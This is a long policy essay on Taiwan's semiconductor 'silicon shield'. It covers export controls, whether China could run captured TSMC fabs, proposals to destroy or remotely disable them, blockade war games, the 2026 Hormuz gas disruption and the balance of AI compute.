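Export controls can weaken the silicon shield, because war cannot cut China off from chips it has already lost. The Taipei Times warned in December 2022 that American controls could leave China "with nothing to lose by invading" if they cut it off from advanced chips completely. McKinney argues that every control imposed in peacetime reduces the shock of war, because Chinese companies have to find substitutes anyway. He adds that if they fail to find any, the controls also make matters worse, because China may then see capturing TSMC as its only chance of catching up in computing.

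China still has a lot to lose. It bought more than $100 billion worth of Taiwanese chips in 2021, and the American controls cover only a small part of what Taiwan makes. Chinese factories still need Taiwanese chips for phones, computers and cars, many of which are exported. The controls have probably reduced China's dependence on TSMC most in AI.

US policy on AI chip sales to China has gone back and forth. The Trump administration cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) attributes the softer policy to fear of China's controls on rare earths. Since TSMC makes the H200's processor, these sales gave China more to lose in a war over Taiwan. The licensing rule of November 2026 then partly reversed that effect.

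An unreliable supply of chips may do little to deter war, even while the chips are arriving. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Leaders who depend on a supply and expect to lose it have a reason to fight before it is cut off. If Copeland is right, China's expectations about future chip sales matter more than how many chips it bought this year, and repeated changes in American policy make those sales hard to predict.

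Supporters of the controls can reply that an attack in the next few years is the more urgent danger, and that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces. In March 2021 Philip Davidson, the admiral then commanding American forces in the region, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. Many defence planners doubt that China could be ready so soon. Pham and Scholten admit that their case against broad controls assumes the risk of war is spread over a long period, and that people who expect an early war might reasonably prefer a technological lead now. They recommend narrow controls on technology with direct military uses, and say these controls should have end dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

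China's government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so neither side can attribute all of the country's progress to them. Without the controls, China would probably still have reduced its dependence on Taiwan, though more slowly.

### An example with invented numbers

The disagreements are easier to compare in a formula. Suppose that China's leaders work out the net value of an attack, N, as follows:

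N = V + sG − dL − W − rI

All the values below are invented and have no unit. Only their relative size matters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Political value of taking Taiwan | 60 |
| s | Chance that captured fabs would run | 0.1 |
| G | What running fabs would be worth to China | 40 |
| d | China's dependence on the chips it would lose, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| L | Cost of losing them if it were fully dependent | 30 |
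| W | Cost of the war with Taiwan itself | 40 |
| r | Chance that the United States intervenes | 0.5 |
| I | Cost to China if it does | 60 |

N starts at −21, so an attack would not be worthwhile. The next table shows three changes, each added to the ones before it.

| Change | Calculation | N |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 4 − 15 − 40 − 30 | −21 |
| China makes more of its own chips, and d falls to 0.25 | 60 + 4 − 7.5 − 40 − 30 | −13.5 |
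| The United States needs Taiwan less, and r falls to 0.3 | 60 + 4 − 7.5 − 40 − 18 | −1.5 |
| China gets better at running captured fabs, and s rises to 0.5 | 60 + 20 − 7.5 − 40 − 18 | +14.5 |

With these numbers, an attack would be worthwhile only if s rises and at least one of the other changes also occurs. Raising s has the largest effect, but on its own it brings N only to −5.

The objection that Beijing wanted Taiwan before the island made chips is a claim about V. If V were 100 instead of 60, N would start at +19, and even complete dependence on Taiwanese chips and no chance of running the fabs would lower N only to zero. McKinney's reply works for lower values of V, where the chips can still change N from positive to negative.

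Oeuillet's objection concerns r, the chance that the United States intervenes. If the United States would defend Taiwan for its location alone, r stays at 0.5 without the chip industry. N is then 60 − 40 − 30, or −10, so Taiwan would be safe without a silicon shield. But if r would fall to 0.3 without the chips, N becomes +2, and the chips prevent the attack. A change of 0.1 in r moves N by 6, twice as much as the same change in d. On these numbers, how much the United States values Taiwan's chips matters more than how many of them China buys.

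The formula leaves out some connections between its terms. If captured fabs kept running, China would not lose their chips, so the formula should subtract that loss only when the fabs fail. With that correction, the last result rises from +14.5 to +18.25. A second correction would lower the result. If China could make good chips at home, it would have less use for TSMC's fabs, so G should fall along with d.

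It also treats the decision as a choice between attacking now and never attacking, though China's leaders can wait. If they expect both China and the United States to need Taiwan's chips less each year, they have a reason to put off an attack even when N is already positive.

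## Could China seize the fabs and run them?

In the invented example, raising the chance that captured fabs would run changed the result most. Most people who have spoken publicly about that chance put it near zero. Mark Liu warned that nobody could control TSMC by force because its fabs depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world" for chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis, van Gerven reports in *TSMC chairman*. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told parliament that even if China got hold of the "golden hen", the hen would lay no golden eggs, Gizmodo reported. Taiwan News adds that he saw no need for the United States to destroy the fabs, because foreign suppliers could stop them by withholding parts and machines.

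David Sacks, a China specialist (not the investor who later advised President Trump on AI), applied the argument to American toolmakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023). Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA build machines that lay down thin films or find tiny defects. Sacks wrote that China could not even maintain captured equipment without these companies' support.

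All three men had reasons to make capture sound pointless. Liu and Chen wanted to discourage an invasion, and Chen and Sacks were arguing against American proposals to destroy the fabs. Whether they were right depends on what a fab uses up and how fast.

### What a captured fab would run out of

The table assumes that foreign suppliers stop serving a leading-edge fab completely.

| Input | How long stocks would last | Chinese substitute |
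|---|---|---|
| Parts and servicing for EUV scanners | No reliable public figure | None |
| Parts and servicing for other machines | No reliable figure for TSMC; 12 to 18 months before output declines, on one estimate for Chinese fabs | Fairly good for etching and thin films, weak for inspection |
| Photoresist | At most about a year before it spoils; TSMC's stock is not public | Some for older processes, none in volume for EUV |
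| Helium | About six weeks in liquid form; TSMC's stock is not public | Limited, since China imports most of its own |
| Design software | Not needed for chips already in production | Usable for older processes |
| Customers' designs | Existing masks would keep working for a time | A few Chinese designs |
| Electricity | About 11 days of natural gas for the whole island | Fuel shipped from China |
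| Water | No reliable public figure | None needed if reservoirs and pipes survive |
| Engineers | Depends on how many stay | Staff from Chinese fabs, who have not run EUV in production |

The EUV scanners are the weakest point. According to the Taipei Times, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in 2024 that the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how many weeks or months that would take. For example, the mirror that collects light from the tin plasma slowly loses reflectivity and must be replaced. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself under joint contracts with ASML, so its engineers could keep the machines running for a while, but they could not make a new mirror.

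Engineers could strip some scanners to repair others, as Russian airlines did with their Boeing and Airbus jets after the sanctions of 2022. This works better when the broken machines need different parts. As an invented example, suppose that a fab has 100 scanners and a fifth of the working ones break each month. If the 20 that break in the first month need different parts, and each stripped scanner yields enough for four repairs, engineers can strip four of them and fix the other 16. At that rate the fleet shrinks by 4 percent a month, and half of it still works after about 17 months. But if the same mirror has worn out in every broken scanner, stripping them gains nothing, and half the fleet is gone in about three months. ASML presumably knows which case is closer to the truth, but it has not published this.

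There is some evidence on the other machines, and it counts against Sacks. When the United States tightened its controls in October 2022, Lam and KLA withdrew their engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The company cut jobs and had to delay its expansion, but its fab kept running, and by 2026 the company was outselling Samsung in China. However, YMTC doesn't use EUV, and it could still get help from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The table's estimate of 12 to 18 months comes from the debate over the MATCH Act and assumes that ASML's engineers leave too. If Congress passes the Act, what happens at Chinese fabs will show whether that estimate is right.

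Japanese companies make nearly all EUV photoresist. It usually spoils within six to twelve months, so a fab can't store several years' supply. This dependence became a problem for Korea in July 2019, when Japan tightened exports of EUV resist during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Samsung bought resist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium instead, which shows how a buyer can get around an embargo.

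Fabs use helium to cool wafers and machines. In 2025 Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). War then disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and by July 2026 the United States had become Taiwan's main helium supplier, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). An occupied Taiwan would probably lose American helium, and its fabs would need months to approve a new source. Russia could supply some, but China might have little to spare. It temporarily banned helium exports in July 2026, which suggested that it expected the shortage to last, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026).

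A fab needs no new design software to keep making its existing chips, because it already has the masks. New chips are harder to produce. American and European companies own 94 percent of the intellectual property behind advanced processors and China owns 4 percent, according to *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a 2023 RAND Corporation study by Martin, Baldwin and colleagues. They also point out that a leading-edge chip is useless outside the product it was designed for. China could keep making Apple's phone processors, for example, but would have no iPhones to put them in. Nvidia's processors would be far more useful if China could get enough high-bandwidth memory for them. A few Chinese designs already fit TSMC's newest lines, such as a 3 nm phone chip that TSMC began making for Xiaomi in 2025. Huawei would first have to adapt its AI processors, which could take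 a year or more.

The fabs also depend on revenue from foreign customers. *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that about 65 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2022 came from North America and about 10 percent from China. A Chinese government that had just fought a war for Taiwan could presumably afford to subsidise the fabs, at least for some years.

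Electricity is less of a problem than the 11 days suggest. Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*. Tom Miller, in *Usines de puces électroniques*, adds that liquefied gas produced 48 percent of the island's electricity in 2025 and that TSMC used about a tenth of the island's electricity. These figures would be alarming in a blockade, but after a conquest China could send its own tankers if the gas terminals and power lines had survived the fighting. The water supply would also have to survive. During the 2021 drought, TSMC hired tanker trucks to bring in water and the government stopped irrigating farmland. Nobody has published how long the water in the fabs' own tanks would last.

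China would also need the engineers who run the fabs. In April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, and TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours, but it had its full staff and could call its suppliers. After an invasion, many of those people would be dead, abroad or unwilling to help. Collins and Erickson (2024) write in *Annexation of Taiwan* that some might refuse to work or sabotage equipment, and that allied forces might evacuate others. They add that even a little "quiet quitting" could ruin output.

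Engineers forced to work in a seized fab could plausibly sabotage it by setting machines slightly wrong, which soldiers can't detect. Small errors matter because they multiply across steps. If each of 1,000 manufacturing steps goes right 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the chips work. At 99.9 percent, only 37 percent do.

### Years instead of months

McKinney doesn't deny that captured fabs would need foreign help, but he argues that China would have years to replace it. In that time, Chinese engineers would probably reach a "good enough" solution, so he thinks officials who call the fabs worthless to an invader are almost inviting an invasion. His evidence, from August 2023, is that SMIC had made 7 nm chips with DUV machines, which had surprised many experts.

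In December 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had made Huawei's latest phone processor with a denser process than its 7 nm one. The new process still fell well short of the 5 nm process that TSMC had been selling since 2020.

This supports McKinney on the skill of Chinese engineers, but not on whether China could keep a captured EUV line running. SMIC got more out of its scanners than their designers intended while ASML was still servicing them and Japanese companies were still selling it chemicals. A captured line would have neither the service nor the chemicals. To keep it running for years, China would have to make the mirrors and other parts itself, and by then it would be close to building its own scanner. Judging by the Shenzhen prototype, China is unlikely to reach that point before the 2030s.

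While China spent years trying to restart the fabs, the rest of the world would be building replacements. Collins and Erickson think replacing Taiwan's fabs elsewhere would take at least two or three years, and more realistically five. China might therefore get the 3 nm lines running at about the time 3 nm capacity stopped being scarce. It would gain most from capturing the fabs if the embargo collapsed early, and the companies and governments enforcing the embargo would be losing money every month.

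### What China would get even if the newest lines stopped

TSMC's original 7 nm process, in production since 2018, doesn't use EUV. China already has hundreds of DUV scanners and people who know how to run them, so these lines are the part of TSMC's advanced capacity most likely to survive a seizure. The lines are also large. TSMC's revenue from 7 nm-generation chips was roughly $15 billion in 2025, more than SMIC's total revenue, although some of those chips come from a later version of the process that uses EUV for a few layers. For AI, these lines may be the most valuable thing China could capture, because Huawei designs its processors for 7 nm and SMIC can't make enough of them.

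Taiwan also has older fabs. Some belong to TSMC and others to UMC, Powerchip and Vanguard, which together had about 9 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2021, according to figures that Martin and colleagues reproduce. China already has plenty of such capacity, so seizing these fabs would add little to its output, but their customers outside China would lose an alternative to Chinese suppliers. The Hoover Institution makes a related point about the newest fabs. If they failed to restart, everyone would have to rely on older chips, and China is on course to become the largest producer of those. Seizing a fab it can't run could therefore still benefit China if its rivals need the chips more than it does.

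China could also learn from the machines in the fabs. TSMC probably has more than 100 EUV scanners, each with a full set of Zeiss mirrors. Optics are the main obstacle for China's prototype EUV scanner, and Chinese engineers could study these mirrors or perhaps build them into their own machines. They could also copy TSMC's records of how it sets up each manufacturing step. Harit and Budania (2026), in *The Global Microchip Conflict*, expect such access to shorten China's learning curve and weaken Western export controls. This access would help most with steps that don't involve EUV, such as etching and cleaning. The recorded settings are specific to particular machines, so they would spare China some experiments but not give it a finished process.

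China would gain less from seizing finished chips than from running the fabs. A leading-edge wafer spends three months or more in the fab, so a captured fab would contain many unfinished wafers, most of which would become scrap if the line stopped. No public figure shows how many finished AI processors are in Taiwan on a given day.

Skilled people may matter more than any of this. Liang Mong-song, one of TSMC's leading researchers, left for Samsung and in 2017 became joint chief executive of SMIC, which reached 7 nm under him. Collins and Erickson compare the possible gain with Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German rocket specialists to the United States after 1945 and, by the US Army's estimate, saved its programme ten years. But Liang went to China willingly and most of the Germans were glad to leave a ruined country, while TSMC's engineers would be working for an army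 that had just attacked their country.

### What people in Beijing say about TSMC

In a May 2022 speech, Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research institute that China's state planning agency oversees, said China must recover Taiwan and "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia. The Taipei Times, which reported the speech, noted that the sanctions on Russia had followed an invasion. Chen also wanted to stop TSMC from moving production to the United States. Her speech was more about surviving sanctions than making chips. In the translation in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, she urged China to identify advantages that would scare its opponents and slow their efforts to cut its supply chains. A captured TSMC could serve that purpose even if its fabs ran badly.

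The Chinese government denies that chips are the motive. In December 2021 its Taiwan Affairs Office published a long rejection of the broken nest proposal. McKinney describes the official position as a familiar one, that China wanted unification before semiconductors existed. In later complaints, however, the office accused Taiwan's government of giving the industry to the Americans. In December 2024 its spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, warned that this "selling out" would make Taiwanese companies lose their competitive edge (Xin 2024, *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries*).

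Many Taiwanese experts agree with the official denial, which proves little by itself because no government would admit to wanting a war for factories. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Academia Sinica in Taipei, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism, "not for TSMC". But a government that wanted Taiwan for other reasons would still prefer to get the fabs in working order, and that would make it favour a takeover without a war.

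### Taking over without a war

American intelligence agencies concluded in early 2026 that China had no current plan to attack Taiwan by 2027 and preferred other means, according to a question put to Chinese officials and recorded in the Taiwan Security Monitor's *Resolving the Taiwan issue is a matter for the Chinese people themselves*. A week earlier, with the Strait of Hormuz closed and Taiwan worried about gas, China's Taiwan Affairs Office had promised the island reliable energy after "peaceful unification", according to the Monitor's *After peaceful unification, Taiwan will have reliable guarantees*. The offer implies a threat, because China is also the country most able to cut off Taiwan's energy supplies.

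Collins and Erickson describe how China might take over TSMC. China stops and inspects ships bound for Taiwan, tightening or loosening the quarantine as it likes, while the United States hesitates to fire first. China then offers to lift the quarantine if Chinese state companies get control of TSMC, and leaves Taiwan nominally self-governing. They compare this with Germany's takeover of the undamaged Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia just before the Second World War.

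They also suggest defences. Taiwan's government could hold a "golden share", which would let it veto any buyer. American courts or regulators could try to freeze the sale, since investors based in the United States own 41 percent of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei and 68 percent of those traded in New York. These measures would stop a disguised purchase on the stock market, but they would not stop a Taiwanese government under siege from handing the company over, because American courts can't decide who runs a fab in Taiwan.

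In 2022, RAND ran an exercise with people from Congress, the executive branch and companies that depend on chips to explore whether ASML and other suppliers would keep serving TSMC under Chinese control. In one scenario, Taiwan gave in to a quarantine after a year of debate, and China took over the fabs without interrupting production. The company players wanted to continue business as usual and feared rash American restrictions more than the new owners. The government players wanted to restrict the flow of technology at once. Martin and colleagues concluded that the United States would have to live with the new arrangement for several years, because nobody had built enough fabs elsewhere. This was a single exercise that ruled out war and had nobody playing China, and they do not treat its results as definitive. In the scenario, many skilled Taiwanese also left once Chinese rule became harsher,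 so the fabs might decline even with foreign support.

Collins and Erickson think the suppliers' attitude would depend on how the United States had behaved. ASML and the Japanese chemical company Shin-Etsu follow American restrictions today because they would rather lose Chinese sales than defy Washington. If the United States had just let China close off Taiwan, the suppliers would take its threats less seriously. Its allies might also refuse to join what Collins and Erickson call an "economic murder-suicide pact", since an embargo would cut off the chips their own industries need.

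In 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the United States stopped treating the city as separate from China in its export rules. Treating Taiwan the same way would subject every ASML service visit there to the controls on China. But Hong Kong made few chips, so the decision cost American companies little. A closer precedent is how the United States treats the Korean memory plants in China. Governments that were afraid to shut TSMC down would probably treat it similarly, supplying enough equipment to keep it running but not to upgrade it. China would then own the best fabs in the world for a few years, until newer ones elsewhere overtook them.

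## Could the fabs be disabled, destroyed or cut off?

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. Destroying them at the start of an invasion would prevent China from running them or bargaining with them.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, a threat to make an attack fail, from deterrence by punishment, a threat to harm the attacker so much that even a successful attack wouldn't be worthwhile. McKinney and Harris think denial no longer works for Taiwan because China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China's forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore propose a form of punishment that doesn't require the United States to fight.

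Destroying the fabs is one part of the plan. Taiwan would also prepare for guerrilla war and announce that it would fire missiles at chip factories in China. The United States would organise sanctions, take in Taiwanese chip engineers, and perhaps let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. It would also assure China that it did not plan to support Taiwanese independence, so that leaving Taiwan alone would seem less like losing it.

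### Whether China would believe the threat

To deter an invasion, Taiwan's leaders would threaten to destroy the fabs, but they would have to carry out the threat after it had failed. By then the fabs would be one of a defeated Taiwan's few remaining sources of income, and its leaders might be hoping for decent surrender terms. China can foresee that they might not go through with it, so McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that a confirmed invasion would trigger. A false alarm, however, would destroy the island's main industry in peacetime.

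McKinney later wrote that the idea came partly from a Chinese science fiction series, *The Three-Body Problem*, in which humans hold off an alien invasion by threatening to expose both home worlds to destruction. The threat fails in the last novel, when the aliens attack as soon as control of it passes to someone they judge too kind to carry it out.

The historical example in the original article is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded in the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but it had little reason to, because Sweden was selling it around 10 million tonnes of ore a year.

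According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, compared destroying the fabs with Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940. France had promised its former ally that Germany would never get the ships, but Britain did not trust the promise, and its attack killed nearly 1,300 French sailors. When German troops came for the French ships at Toulon two years later, the crews kept the promise by sinking them.

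The invented example used earlier for China's decision shows roughly how strongly China would have to believe the threat. In its last row, an attack was worth +14.5 to China, largely because captured fabs had an even chance of running. If China were certain that Taiwan would wreck them, the value would fall to −5.5. For the value to fall below zero, China's leaders would have to put the chance of that at nearly three-quarters. With the starting values, where captured fabs had only a 10 percent chance of running, certainty would lower the result only from −21 to −25. The threat therefore matters most if China could get the fabs working, which McKinney expects and Taiwanese officials deny.

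### The objections

Eric Chan, a strategist with the US Air Force, thinks the proposal was better suited to an earlier generation of Chinese leaders. In a podcast debate, *Broken Nest* (McKinney, Harris and Chan, 2022), he pointed out that Xi Jinping had accepted economic damage when he cracked down on Hong Kong, technology companies and private tutoring. Chan expects Xi to fear losing food and fuel much more than losing chips, and to have already factored in the economic cost of a war. He wants the United States to threaten a war large enough to endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. McKinney answered that the party had staked its legitimacy on making China modern and prosperous by 2049, which it could not do without chips. Chinese suppliers then met only about a tenth of the country's chip demand.

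Roger Cliff of the US Army War College mostly agrees with Chan about the chips. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of its economy, and a war would probably end them. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, considers the loss of the chip industry minor by comparison. That is doubtful, because McKinsey's estimate of what China would lose without Taiwanese chips was about three times as large as the loss of those exports. But a war would stop the fabs for a long time even if nobody destroyed them, so the threat to destroy them adds only the difference between a long stoppage and a permanent one.

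Cliff also rejects the premise that China could already conquer Taiwan. War games published in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, support his view. The organisers played out an invasion 24 times, and China failed to take the island in most of the games in which the United States fought. Cliff would give priority to denial, meaning the ability to defeat an invasion, though he accepts that anything that makes an attack more damaging to China helps deter one.

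Harris said in the debate that Taiwan's leaders treat the chip industry as a way "to keep the free world in", and that he wants it "to keep China out". These aims partly conflict, because the United States would have one less reason to defend Taiwan if the fabs were certain to be lost on the first day of a war. McKinney and Harris can accept that because they would rather the United States did not fight, but a Taiwanese government counting on American help may not.

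The proposal became a public quarrel in May 2023, when Seth Moulton, an American congressman, said the United States should make it clear to China that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if it invades. Michèle Flournoy was replying to him when she objected to the cost to the world economy. Within days Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said his forces would not tolerate anyone bombing facilities in Taiwan, Taiwan News reported. McKinney and Harris had intended Taiwan to make the decision, but by now much of the discussion was about Americans destroying the fabs.

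One reason was Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official who had said in 2023 that the matter was too important to leave to Taiwan. He argued that if Taiwan showed it was unwilling to destroy TSMC, China would see this as weakness and be more likely to invade (The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*). In February 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan* (2024).

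Colby has run policy at the Pentagon since April 2025. At his confirmation hearing he was more restrained, promising military options for "denying an attack on Taiwan at a reasonable level of cost and risk", the Taipei Times reported. He also repeated that Taiwan was "not existential" for the United States. In March 2026 the Republican chairman of the Senate's armed services committee criticised him because the new defence strategy, which Colby had helped to write, did not mention Taiwan (Breaking Defense's *Strong and clear but quiet* (2026)). The American government has never announced a policy of destroying the fabs.

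Talking about destroying the fabs does harm even if nobody ever does it. David Sacks writes that Chinese state media began reporting an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and that China's foreign minister repeated the phrase a month later. Sacks fears that Taiwanese people will be less willing to resist China if they believe their main ally plans to wreck the island's best-known industry. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that losing the fabs could hurt Taiwan more than China, and that a signal doesn't work just because sending it requires a sacrifice.

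### A switch for the scanners

A less violent possibility is to disable the chipmaking machines remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML can shut down its EUV scanners using the access it has for servicing and updates (TechCentral carries the full article). American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had told Dutch officials that it could disable the machines.

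All the sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Nobody has said publicly whether the shutdown is permanent, who would order it, or whether anyone has tried it on a machine in a working fab. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has rehearsed using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

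McKinney would rather disable the machines with a switch than with explosives. A switch could stop them all almost at once, an accident would be less likely, and the threat would be easier to believe because a Dutch company and the Dutch government would be involved. If the shutdown can be reversed, leaders also have less reason to hesitate. They could order it at the first landing, while they still controlled the island, and restart the fabs if the invasion failed.

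But locking the scanners is reversible, so a conqueror could bargain to have them unlocked. McKinney argues in the same article that a threat to the fabs deters best when the fabs are certain never to work again. If the scanners were only locked, the conqueror would have years to press the Dutch government to unlock them, and car and phone makers short of chips would press for this too. In RAND's 2022 exercise, the players representing companies wanted to keep supplying TSMC under Chinese control.

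The switch also covers only the EUV scanners, which China would find hardest to keep running anyway. To disable TSMC's original 7 nm lines, which don't use EUV, the defenders would still have to withhold parts and servicing or physically damage the lines.

McKinney's own worry is that, before attacking, China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. In February 2023 Chinese ships cut both cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, apparently by accident. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced a Chinese ship's captain to three years in prison for deliberately damaging another cable. McKinney thinks Taiwan needs a satellite network such as Starlink, because the service it was buying from OneWeb would be easier to jam.

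A machine could in principle instead stop unless it regularly received permission to continue. Cutting the cables would then shut the fabs down instead of protecting them, but an ordinary cable fault would also shut them down. There is no public evidence that ASML's machines work this way.

### What earthquakes and power cuts do to a fab

Accidents show how easily fabs stop and how long they take to restart. The figures come from company statements and press reports at the time.

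| Event | Cause | Recovery | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu, Taiwan, September 1999 | Magnitude 7.6 earthquake and loss of power | Up to about two weeks | Memory prices jumped worldwide |
| Tainan, Taiwan, February 2016 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | Most machines within three days | More than 100,000 wafers late, some by 50 days |
| Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | About a month | Western Digital lost storage chips for 6 million terabytes |
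| Austin, Texas, February 2021 | Loss of power in a winter storm | About six weeks | At least $270 million for Samsung |
| Naka, Japan, March 2021 | Fire that damaged 23 machines | About 100 days | Carmakers worldwide short of chips |
| Taiwan, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | More than 70 percent of TSMC's machines within ten hours | About $90 million for TSMC after insurance |
| Southern Taiwan, January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | Most production within days | About $160 million for TSMC after insurance |

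TSMC copes with earthquakes much better than it did in 1999, because it has anchored its machines and strengthened its buildings. A power cut does more harm than its length suggests, because wafers that are partway through a step are often ruined, the clean room's air gets contaminated, and engineers have to recalibrate and retest the machines before production can resume.

The fire at the Japanese company Renesas's Naka fab is probably the closest of these to war damage, because it destroyed machines instead of just interrupting them. It burned about 600 square metres and damaged 23 machines. Recovery took over three months, even though Toyota and other customers sent people to help, toolmakers found replacements quickly, and at times more than 1,000 outside workers were on site each day. A fab in a war zone would have more damaged machines and much less help.

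But every fab in the table recovered. A brief attack or power cut would deprive Taiwan's customers of weeks or months of output. Stopping production for years would require destroying a lot of equipment or keeping the island short of power and materials.

### Blockade

Restricting Taiwan's energy supply is easier than invading the island. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only about 11 days' worth of natural gas, its main fuel for electricity. It has about 150 days' worth of oil, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*, but oil generates little of its electricity.

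CSIS ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, set in 2028. The organisers fixed how far each side would escalate in 21 games, from inspections by China's coast guard to open war, and let the players decide in the other five. China could do serious harm in the games, above all to Taiwan's energy supply, but CSIS's *Lights Out?* concludes that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China too. Players on both sides were reluctant to escalate but did so anyway (Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025)). In the most violent games, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more.

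Gas ran out after about ten days and coal after about seven weeks. If China also attacked the power grid, electricity production could fall to 20 percent of normal, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking (Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity* (2025)). TSMC normally uses almost a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so supplying it in full would take about half of what was left, leaving the rest for hospitals, water pumps, homes and all other users.

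An airlift could not keep the fabs powered, because aircraft cannot carry liquefied gas. Taiwan also has about eight times as many people as West Berlin had when the United States and Britain supplied it by air in 1948. FlightGlobal reports that CSIS thinks an airlift would tie up nearly all American long-range transport aircraft. Those aircraft could easily carry chips out, because a year's output weighs very little, but the fabs could not make any without power. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that CSIS recommends larger fuel reserves, spare transformers, reopening Taiwan's last nuclear plant and improving the US Navy's ability to escort convoys. If China used its full strength, supplies would not get through without American help.

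War games don't predict what governments will do. The players know that nobody will die, and the organisers have to assume how well ships and missiles work. The estimates of how long fuel would last are more reliable, because they depend mainly on the size of the stocks.

### What the closure of Hormuz did

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was a partial test of how Taiwan copes when its gas imports are cut. Qatar had supplied 33.7 percent of Taiwan's liquefied gas in 2025, according to Infobae's *Taiwán asegura que su suministro de gas natural está "garantizado" hasta septiembre* (2026), and Iranian attacks stopped production at Qatar's main gas complex. Taiwan was lucky with the timing, because the cargoes due in early March had already passed through the strait when the war began (Shan and Khan, *No power rationing required*, 2026). The government had bought gas elsewhere for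 the second half of the month, and by May it had secured enough to last until September.

Taiwan avoided power cuts by outbidding other buyers, with spot prices at about twice their pre-war level, and the United States became its largest supplier in April. Poorer countries had to ration energy and close factories (Arab48, *كيف تجنّبت صناعة الرقائق في تايوان أخطر أزمة اقتصاديّة في تاريخها؟*, 2026). The Taiwanese government proposed $19.8 billion in extra spending, nearly 70 percent of it for energy, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. In late July the war spread to the Red Sea, and the government brought forward its winter fuel planning (Chuang, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, 2026).

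As with helium, Taiwan coped because ships could still reach it after it lost a supplier. With foreign reserves of almost $600 billion, it could buy from anyone who had gas to sell. In a Chinese blockade, money would not help because tankers could not reach the ports. The government plans to have storage for 24 days of gas by 2027, compared with about three weeks in Japan and about a month in South Korea. The extra 12 or 13 days would give the United States a little longer to decide whether to escort ships, but the gas would be unlikely to last through a determined blockade.

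### Who would lose more computing power?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that losing Taiwan would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI, because American companies get almost all their accelerators from TSMC, while China makes some of its own. If so, China might gain from the fabs' destruction if it were falling behind, even though it also buys from them. The usual argument about Taiwan assumes that China wants the fabs to survive.

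The figures available to test this are rough. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, counting a chip with twice the H100's processing speed as two. Earlier that year, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. They could identify only a minority of the clusters, so applying their shares to Epoch's total is a guess.

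| In H100s | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, end of 2025 | About 11 million | About 2 million |
| New supply that needs Taiwan | Nearly all | Up to about 0.9 million licensed from December 2025 to May 2026 |
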